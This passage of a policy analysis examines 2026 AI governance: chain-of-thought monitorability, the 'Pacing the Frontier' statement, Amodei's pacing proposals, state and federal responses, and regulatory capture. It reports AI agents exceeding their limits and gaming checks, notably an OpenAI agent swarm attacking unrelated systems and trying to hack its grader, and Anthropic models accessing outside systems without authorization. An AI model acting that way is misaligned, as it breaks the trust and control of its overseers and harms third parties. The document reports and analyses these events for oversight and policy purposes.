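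The looped design may also be the smaller part of the problem. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for unrelated reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) conclude that the conditions for monitoring are getting worse as models advance, which a norm about design alone would not stop.

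### What binds the companies

The Forum's brief doesn't commit members to following the norms, and there is no procedure for dealing with those that don't. The main legal duty comes from the EU. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to tell the AI Office about changes that materially affect the risks and how to manage them. Examples include a new design that greatly improves efficiency and a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". The chapter also lists transparency into chains of thought as a possible safeguard.

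Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes the Code as turning the paper's request for reporting into a filing with the AI Office. This is unlikely, because the final Code came out on July 10, 2025, five days before the paper was published. But Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper and led one of the Code's working groups, and the ideas were already circulating among the people who worked on both.

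OpenAI said it would comply with the Code, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office an unredacted report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. It can sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it first sends an interim version that includes any material changes of this kind. So a European regulator should learn promptly when a new model's reasoning becomes much harder to read.

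The Code doesn't forbid the release of such a model. But if the company has relied on monitoring to argue that the risks are acceptable, it must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would make that argument fail, and update its report if one of them occurs. This could matter for OpenAI, which calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to achieve it. However, the public may never see these reports, and a company could replace the argument with another.

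The Code seems to have had some effect on company policy. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (August 2025) lists training data filtering, staged access and "chain-of-thought transparency" as safeguards. All three appear in the same order in the Code's list of examples, so the developer more likely took the idea from the Code than from the paper.

In the United States, California requires a company's safety framework to cover ten subjects. Keeping a model's reasoning readable is not one of them, so developers have no duty to do it unless they promise to in their own frameworks.

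Britain has done more to study the problem than to regulate it. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. The institute has since tracked monitorability in its tests of unreleased models, which gives the government evidence that doesn't come only from the developers. Joseph Bloom, one of the 2025 authors, worked on both of the institute's 2026 reports. But in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though it hopes that best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

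The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI systems. That would reverse the Forum's presumption that a large enough advance can justify some loss of that ability.

### Did it need 41 authors?

A skeptic could object that the paper contained little new and that a handful of people could have summarized the existing work. Korbak and colleagues reported no experiments of their own. OpenAI researchers had already published the warning about training against a monitor, and other researchers had already built models that reason without text.

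Korbak and colleagues were trying to establish a shared norm. In their announcement, they said they hoped to extend the time during which chains of thought remain readable, so that researchers could learn more from capable models and practice safety techniques under easier conditions. For that purpose, making an original argument mattered less than getting people at the companies designing the models to sign it.

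The dispute over Astra supports the reply up to a point. Within a day of the first report, Marcus (2026) cited the paper against OpenAI in *Red Alert*, and journalists soon noted that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had co-written the paper. Pachocki defended OpenAI's record on monitoring and did not suggest that monitoring was unimportant. He might have said the same if he hadn't signed the paper, since OpenAI itself relies on monitoring. Still, his signature made it harder for the company to treat the criticism as an outsider's complaint.

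However, the signatures gave the critics little to hold OpenAI to, because the text's requests were so modest. A smaller group might have agreed on a firmer request, such as publishing a model's hidden depth before release, but it would probably have included fewer people from the companies that needed to accept that request.

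## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 2026

Korbak and colleagues had asked AI companies to preserve a safety technique. A year later, on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the same companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement is a few paragraphs long and ends with a single request, which no company could meet alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

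The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. They wrote that capabilities might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down, and nobody yet has the means to slow all of them together.

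The signatories are unusually senior. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Jack Clark, who had helped write the joint papers of 2018, 2020 and 2023, also signed. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026). All of them signed as company employees, so the statement lacks the academics and nonprofit researchers who co-wrote the earlier papers. It is also far shorter than those papers and contains almost no detail for officials to borrow.

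### A request that very different people could sign

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the statement as a call to prepare for coordination later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

This wording removes several reasons not to sign. People who want development to continue at full speed can still want a way to slow it down. Those who fear that China would overtake a slower United States can point to the word "international". Employees who worry about rival companies can sign because the tools would apply to the whole frontier, not just their employer.

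Some signatories added comments, and their reasons for signing differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies and countries to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a milder reason, that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it and also know that others share it. A researcher at OpenAI may privately favor a slower pace without knowing whether anyone at Google agrees. With a public list of names, researchers at both companies can see who agrees, even if no official reads it.

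The statement won wide agreement partly by being vague. Its request has no deadline and names no agency, and "support" could mean anything from treaty negotiations to a small research grant. The statement also doesn't describe the tools. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agreed that AI systems may do no more than half of the work in building their successors. They would need a technical way to measure that share, perhaps from records of how companies use their computers, and inspectors whom both countries trusted. Putting both in place could take years, which is a good reason to start before anybody needs them.

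The signatories wanted to build on existing efforts to monitor the release of frontier models. Those efforts are only a partial foundation, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The signatories also asked nothing of their own employers. Schulman seems to have noticed this, since he added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

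The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later made the request more specific. It cited the statement, which by then had over 1,300 signatures, and recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wanted countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and the technical side of verification.

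### What the chief executives promised

On September 4, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The legislators wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government, whereas the employees had wanted the government to act because companies could not.

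Eight days later, Amodei (2026) went well beyond the statement he had signed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though they need not halt training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access similar to employees' access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei compared them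 to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, who see much more than auditors who visit once a year.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where antitrust or other laws stood in the way. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. He expected testing before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves to be harder still.

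Amodei believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a great deal about alignment from existing models, which they could not do in 2023. But he accepted that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. If the lead were eight months, the second step could add at most eight months. The rest of the year or two would depend on the third step, which requires China's cooperation, and he acknowledged that this would be difficult to get.

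*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. on September 12 and that about an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed xAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

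The headline about brakes overstates what the companies promised. None of these messages gives a date, a rate of progress or a model that the company would hold back. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would do the same, and said it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but committed to no specific action.

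In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is real progress on a promise made two months earlier, but its value depends on what the evaluators may see and publish. Redactions had already prevented METR from passing on Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The Associated Press report of Altman's promise for OpenAI gave no starting date.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when led by the company that is winning. This objection is reasonable for limits that companies negotiate among themselves, but less fair to the plan as a whole, since Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and to take part in both later steps.

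### The White House's answer

The employees had addressed their request to the federal government, which showed little interest in setting the pace of AI development. The Associated Press listed pushback from President Trump among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and suggested that anything else would be a bid for regulatory capture.

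On September 29 Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. Its provisions on outside auditors and board committees revived part of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies also agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to meet regularly to set standards. They would also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

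*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

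The employees had asked the government for help because their companies could not slow down alone, and the president told the companies to regulate themselves. The accord could still help prevent accidents, but it does not address the statement's concern that a careful company risks falling behind.

The closest the administration has come to the July request is an incident reporting hotline with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and the administration's encouragement of further cooperation. Two countries that cannot tell each other about accidents are unlikely to coordinate a slowdown, so a hotline might become part of the international effort the employees wanted. By itself, however, it has no effect on the pace of research.

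### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom was more receptive. Six days after Amodei's first essay, he announced California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), directing state agencies to speed up work on two laws he had signed that month. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

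Newsom also wanted experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including SB 53, and to explore how the state and companies could shut down a dangerous model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The order assigned work to state agencies and did not itself require anything new of AI companies.

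The governor's office introduced the experts on September 23 in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The advisers on the final report were Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and finished its recommendations in less than two months.

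They came out on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- They would report more safety incidents and develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
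- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The first of these would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each company decide how safe its models must be. The shutdown power, which would let the state order developers to shut a model down, is also stronger than the vetoed bill's requirement that they keep the ability to do so.

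All of this still needs legislation, and two California bills, AB 1 and SB 27, have yet to pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). At the beginning of December, Newsom was planning another executive order so that agencies could prepare for new AI rules before legislators approved them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026). That could shorten the delay after a law passes, but companies don't have to comply with the bills unless they become law.

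### From tools to a speed limit

Amodei's second essay, also from November, outlines a possible federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI in general. The government could block risky training. A company that finished a much stronger model might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

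A waiting period is much more specific than anything in the July statement, and a regulator could check compliance with the help of evaluators inside the company. It would be hard to decide which models count as "much stronger", since a company could release several modest improvements instead of one large one.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but doubts his underlying assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If that assumption is wrong, a three-month wait may be far too short.

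The table below sets the employees' request, clause by clause, beside California's plans for legislation and Amodei's.

| The employees' request | California's recommendations | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| "the U.S. government" | The state acts; Newsom urges Congress and the president to adopt the same framework or use it as a floor | A federal law, with states free to go further in most areas |
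| "support an international effort" | Not among the main recommendations | Coordination with China, separate from the law |
| "technical and governance tools" | State standards, independent testing, incident reports, shutdown procedures | Risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators |
| "deliberately pace" | Power to cap self-improvement and to shut down models in an emergency | Speed limits, including a possible waiting period |
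| "automated AI development" | Covered by the cap, though the standards apply to all AI developers | Covered by the speed limits |

California's proposals go further than the employees' request in everything except international scope. The employees wanted tools that might be used later, while California would give officials the power to use them and add safety standards largely unrelated to the pace of AI development. But a cap in one state could leave companies elsewhere free to continue, and a state has little ability to negotiate limits with China. The employees wanted an international effort to address the fear of falling behind. Leaving it out makes the proposals easier to enact but gives a company less assurance that its foreign rivals will also slow down.

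Most of the promises and proposals of these months have yet to bind an AI company:

| What someone promised or proposed | Who has to act | By when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International effort on pacing tools (July 28) | US government | No deadline | A hotline with China; Amodei still calling for coordination |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic (September 12) | Anthropic | Immediately | Begun, voluntarily |
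| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI (by September 16) | OpenAI | No date reported | Promised |
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight (September 29) | Six companies | No date reported | Agreed, with no new legal duty |
| State standards, testing, shutdown power and cap (November 18) | California legislature | Becerra promises quick action from January | Not law |
| Five principles for a federal law (November) | Congress | No deadline | Not law; Anthropic has taken first steps voluntarily |

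Some companies have slowed down outside this sequence. OpenAI held back part of its training in August, before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic delayed a model in November. Each company decided for itself when to slow down and for how long.

### What caused the change

The statement's influence is easiest to see in the vocabulary. Amodei used its title for both of his essays and linked to it when he stated his goal. The state legislators wrote of initiatives to "pace the frontier", and Altman used the same phrase. The phrase is distinctive enough that they probably all took it from the statement, directly or through someone else. Amodei also signed the statement, so his essays are the best-documented link between it and anything that followed.

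But Anthropic had taken up the idea earlier. On June 4 it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and it planned to help build the systems for doing so. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The July statement combines these two positions almost exactly by asking a government to help create an option to slow down. The employees may have been broadening support for views their companies already held. Amodei was also impatient with politics by then. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

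Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September, and the statement was not one of them. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. This acceleration could explain the statement as well as the essay, since the employees were also worried about it and could see it at work.

His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident best explains why he moved from asking for tools in July to demanding a slowdown in September. It affected OpenAI similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects it with the company's partial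 pause and quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

Altman had shown some sympathy earlier. On July 29, the day after the statement came out, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was describing earlier conversations, though the timing suggests that the statement prompted him to mention them.

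An Anthropic researcher had also resigned and issued a dire public warning about AI shortly before the chief executives agreed with one another. The Associated Press reported this sequence but did not show that the resignation led to the agreement. The resignation's main effect may have been to add to the political pressure. Berkowitz describes members of Congress begging the House speaker, 51 days before the midterm elections, to keep them in session to deal with AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Executives who feared a harsher law had good reason to endorse a moderate plan, regardless of what their staff had signed in July.

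The case that the statement influenced policy is weakest in California. In his order, Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Kuang also attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI. The shutdown idea dates from 2024, so the statement cannot be its source. The cap on self-improvement addresses the employees' concern, and a public warning from more than a thousand insiders probably made the cap easier to propose. But the governor's office attributed the cap to escalating concern about companies using AI to create new models, and that concern had several sources besides the statement.

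Incidents also explain the White House accord better than the statement does. Its clause on hacking followed disclosures by three of the companies that signed it, including four cases in which Anthropic's models had accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

Most of what happened that autumn would therefore probably have happened without the statement, though it may have sped up the agreement of September 12. By then the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and senior staff at Google DeepMind had signed the same statement as Amodei, so Altman and Hassabis could support a rival's essay knowing that some of their own senior colleagues agreed with much of it. No document shows that this influenced either of them.

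## Shared authorship, credibility and regulatory capture

When the heads of rival AI companies agreed in September 2026 that frontier development needed pacing, not everyone trusted the agreement. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shortly before the agreement was "orchestrated". Joint position papers invite the same doubt, because rivals who sign the same text may be reporting a real danger or may share an interest that outsiders don't.

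Joint authorship makes a position paper more credible because AI companies compete for customers, staff and money, and employees of one company would probably object to a proposal that secretly favored another. If staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all accept a measure, it is probably not an attempt by one of the three to gain an advantage over the other two. But all three could still gain from a rule that burdens a fourth company, or from a mild rule that heads off a stricter one.

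Insiders also see things that outsiders don't, such as unreleased models and tests that went wrong. A warning that could cost the speaker money is more informative than one that could earn some, but it is often hard to tell which kind a warning is. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. Such a statement could scare investors away or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

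Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that alarming talk can backfire on companies if it leads voters to demand regulation, which is some evidence that the talk is sincere. Actions are still better evidence than words, because a company that delays a finished model loses sales whether or not anyone believes its reasons.

### Counting independent opinions

The number of names on a paper can greatly exaggerate how much evidence it carries. Suppose a reader thinks a proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that any given researcher is twice as likely to sign a sound one. If ten researchers judge it independently and all sign, the odds that it is sound rise from 1 to 1 to

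2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose the ten work at two companies, five at each, and the five at each company always reach a view together. The ten signatures then represent two opinions, and the odds are only

2² = 4 to 1,

or 80%. An eleventh signature from either company would add nothing. One from an outsider who had thought about it separately would double the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

Real colleagues agree more than strangers but less than perfectly. For people who each estimate a quantity, such as the probability of a disaster, statisticians have a formula for how many independent estimates the group's average is worth. With *n* people and an average correlation *r* between their errors, it is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If *r* were 0.3, the 41 authors of the paper on chains of thought would be worth

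41 / (1 + 40 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2

independent people. The 1,100 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would be worth about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an assumption, but with any correlation of that size, extra names from the same circle soon stop mattering.

The group of people who write these papers seems small. Jack Clark's name is on at least four joint texts, and several other people have written two or more. Researchers who move between a few companies and nonprofits read the same work, go to the same workshops and often depend on the same funders. A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who declined. Forty-one signatures would be far more impressive if the organizers had asked 45 people than if they had asked 400, but readers rarely learn how many were asked.

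These concerns don't show that the signatories are wrong. If ten engineers all watched a model break out of its test environment, what they saw is excellent evidence, even though they are not ten independent sources. Their lack of independence matters most for judgments that depend on values or forecasts, such as how much risk is acceptable or how soon a model will be able to build its successor.

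AI experts in general also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey of thousands of machine learning researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The paper's own survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject might make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study it.

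### What readers make of a signature

Evidence from medicine suggests that company ties can reduce trust in research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. Of the 503 doctors they approached, 269 replied. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Doctors marked down even rigorous trials when a company had funded them. By analogy, company affiliations might reduce trust in a joint AI paper even when its argument is good, though academic co-authors might restore some of that trust.

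Messages about expert agreement raise people's estimates of that agreement much more than they change people's own views. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised people's estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation. Their own belief in climate change rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. A joint paper on AI can't make as strong a claim, because nobody can honestly say that 97% of experts agree on catastrophic risk.

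The closest thing to such a message about AI is a one-sentence statement from 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Many prominent scientists and company leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Those who disagreed often thought other problems were more urgent, and 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. A survey like this can't show how much the signatures contributed to agreement with the statement.

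Americans already have a low opinion of the people likely to sign joint papers on AI risk. Gallup finds that most have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that this trust has declined. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that US adults saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

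People can accept a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) showed respondents Elon Musk's statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the danger.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes nearest to testing warnings from AI companies. The firm ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, in late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the appeal to the three executives' worries with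 an account of the Hugging Face incident and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

This suggests that a concrete event persuades more people than a famous name, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the choice of messenger may have affected support for the policies less than it affected fear of a catastrophe.

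Larger experiments have varied the message but not who delivers it. In one, described by Nathalie Huber of the University of Zurich, Gilardi and colleagues showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Reading them did not make people less concerned about harms that AI already causes. The study did not test whether a warning works better when rivals give it together.

None of these studies tests shared authorship directly. Such a test would show randomly chosen readers the same proposal under different names: staff of one company, staff of three rivals, academics only, or a mixture. If readers found the rivals no more credible than the single company, the main public argument for joint signatures would be weaker. Researchers should also measure what readers want done about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop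 AI safely were less likely to support regulation, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support it. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that a joint paper could make companies look responsible and so weaken support for the rules it proposes.

### From author to official

Officials are a smaller and better-informed audience than the public, and some of them used to be authors.

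| Person | Joint papers include | Later public role |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Both 2023 papers, while at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of UK AISI |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 paper on evaluations | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Markus Anderljung | Both 2023 papers | Vice-chair of a working group on the EU Code |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 paper on evaluations, 2025 paper on chains of thought | Chair of a working group on the EU Code |
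| Gillian Hadfield | 2023 paper on regulation | Adviser on California's 2026 recommendations |

These moves gave the papers' ideas a way into policy, though the timing limited how much each person could do. Leung joined the British government in October 2023, the same month it published its guidance for frontier developers, so she probably had little time to shape that text from inside. By contrast, Bengio and Anderljung helped run the drafting of the EU Code over several rounds.

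Moves between government and AI companies are more troubling for independence. An official who came from a company may still have friends there, and may expect to need a job in the industry later. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts, who disagreed about whether this was already a serious problem in AI. One predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career fits that prediction. He co-led the group behind California's 2025 report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He went on to co-found the AI company Mistral and lobby for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it.

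Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that every major AI company has hired policy experts from both parties and recent administrations. This is a fair defense of Anthropic against the charge of partisanship, but it makes the general worry about independence worse.

Governments could forbid such moves, but they would lose people who know how the models work. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter reviews of conflicts of interest and better pay for regulators. Former employees also don't always support their old company's positions. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom urging him not to adopt rules that might drive AI startups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI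 the year before, calling the letter "filled with misleading garbage".

### The charge of capture

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

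Sacks added to the charge in August 2026, when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China's would not. In September he told the companies to stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had suggested placing inside companies.

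Companies could capture AI regulation without anyone lying. Officials know that they don't understand frontier models, so they ask people who do, and most of those people work for the leading companies or used to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and this gap in knowledge make AI especially prone to capture. The experts sincerely recommend what they know, which is what their own companies already do. When a law makes those practices compulsory, the leading companies pay almost nothing extra, while their rivals have to catch up. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation so that competitors have to operate "at that level".

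Even when a law requires the same work from every company, the cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 20% for a startup that brings in $50 million.

On this account, joint papers put academics' names on ideas that came partly from companies, so that an industry view looks like a neutral consensus. Independent evaluators can also come from the same circle. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, used to work at OpenAI. But METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it exists to protect the company.

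### What researchers mean by capture

Sacks uses "capture" in its original economic sense, in which established companies seek heavy regulation to keep newcomers out. In recent research, Wei and colleagues define it more broadly, as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By this definition, an industry that persuades legislators to pass a weak law, or none, has also captured them.

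Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control over information in nine. Their examples of agenda-setting included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments, which some experts feared had in effect set the terms for later regulation.

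Most of the experts worried that capture would produce rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One of the two thought that AI developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers before they had a commercial success. That argument no longer applies. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. The other said that such barriers matter little when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point. Most of the experts did not think that US policy had been captured by then, but no law on general-purpose AI was yet in force in any of the places they discussed.

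Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways in which companies capture regulation, then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances. These figures can't show how common capture is, because they depend on which articles the researchers chose, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure its extent. They found that companies and governments most often justified capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. Sacks makes much the same arguments against Anthropic. The two sides therefore use "capture" for opposite complaints, and evidence for one complaint is often evidence against the other.

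*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* tested a small part of the theory. In 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming officials with technical material in public. They may not need to if officials will meet them in private. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

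### The lobbying record

For the most part, the leading companies and their trade associations lobbied to make the main texts less strict, which is the opposite of what they should have done if they wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors.

| Text | Positions | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favored it after amendments | Amended, then vetoed |
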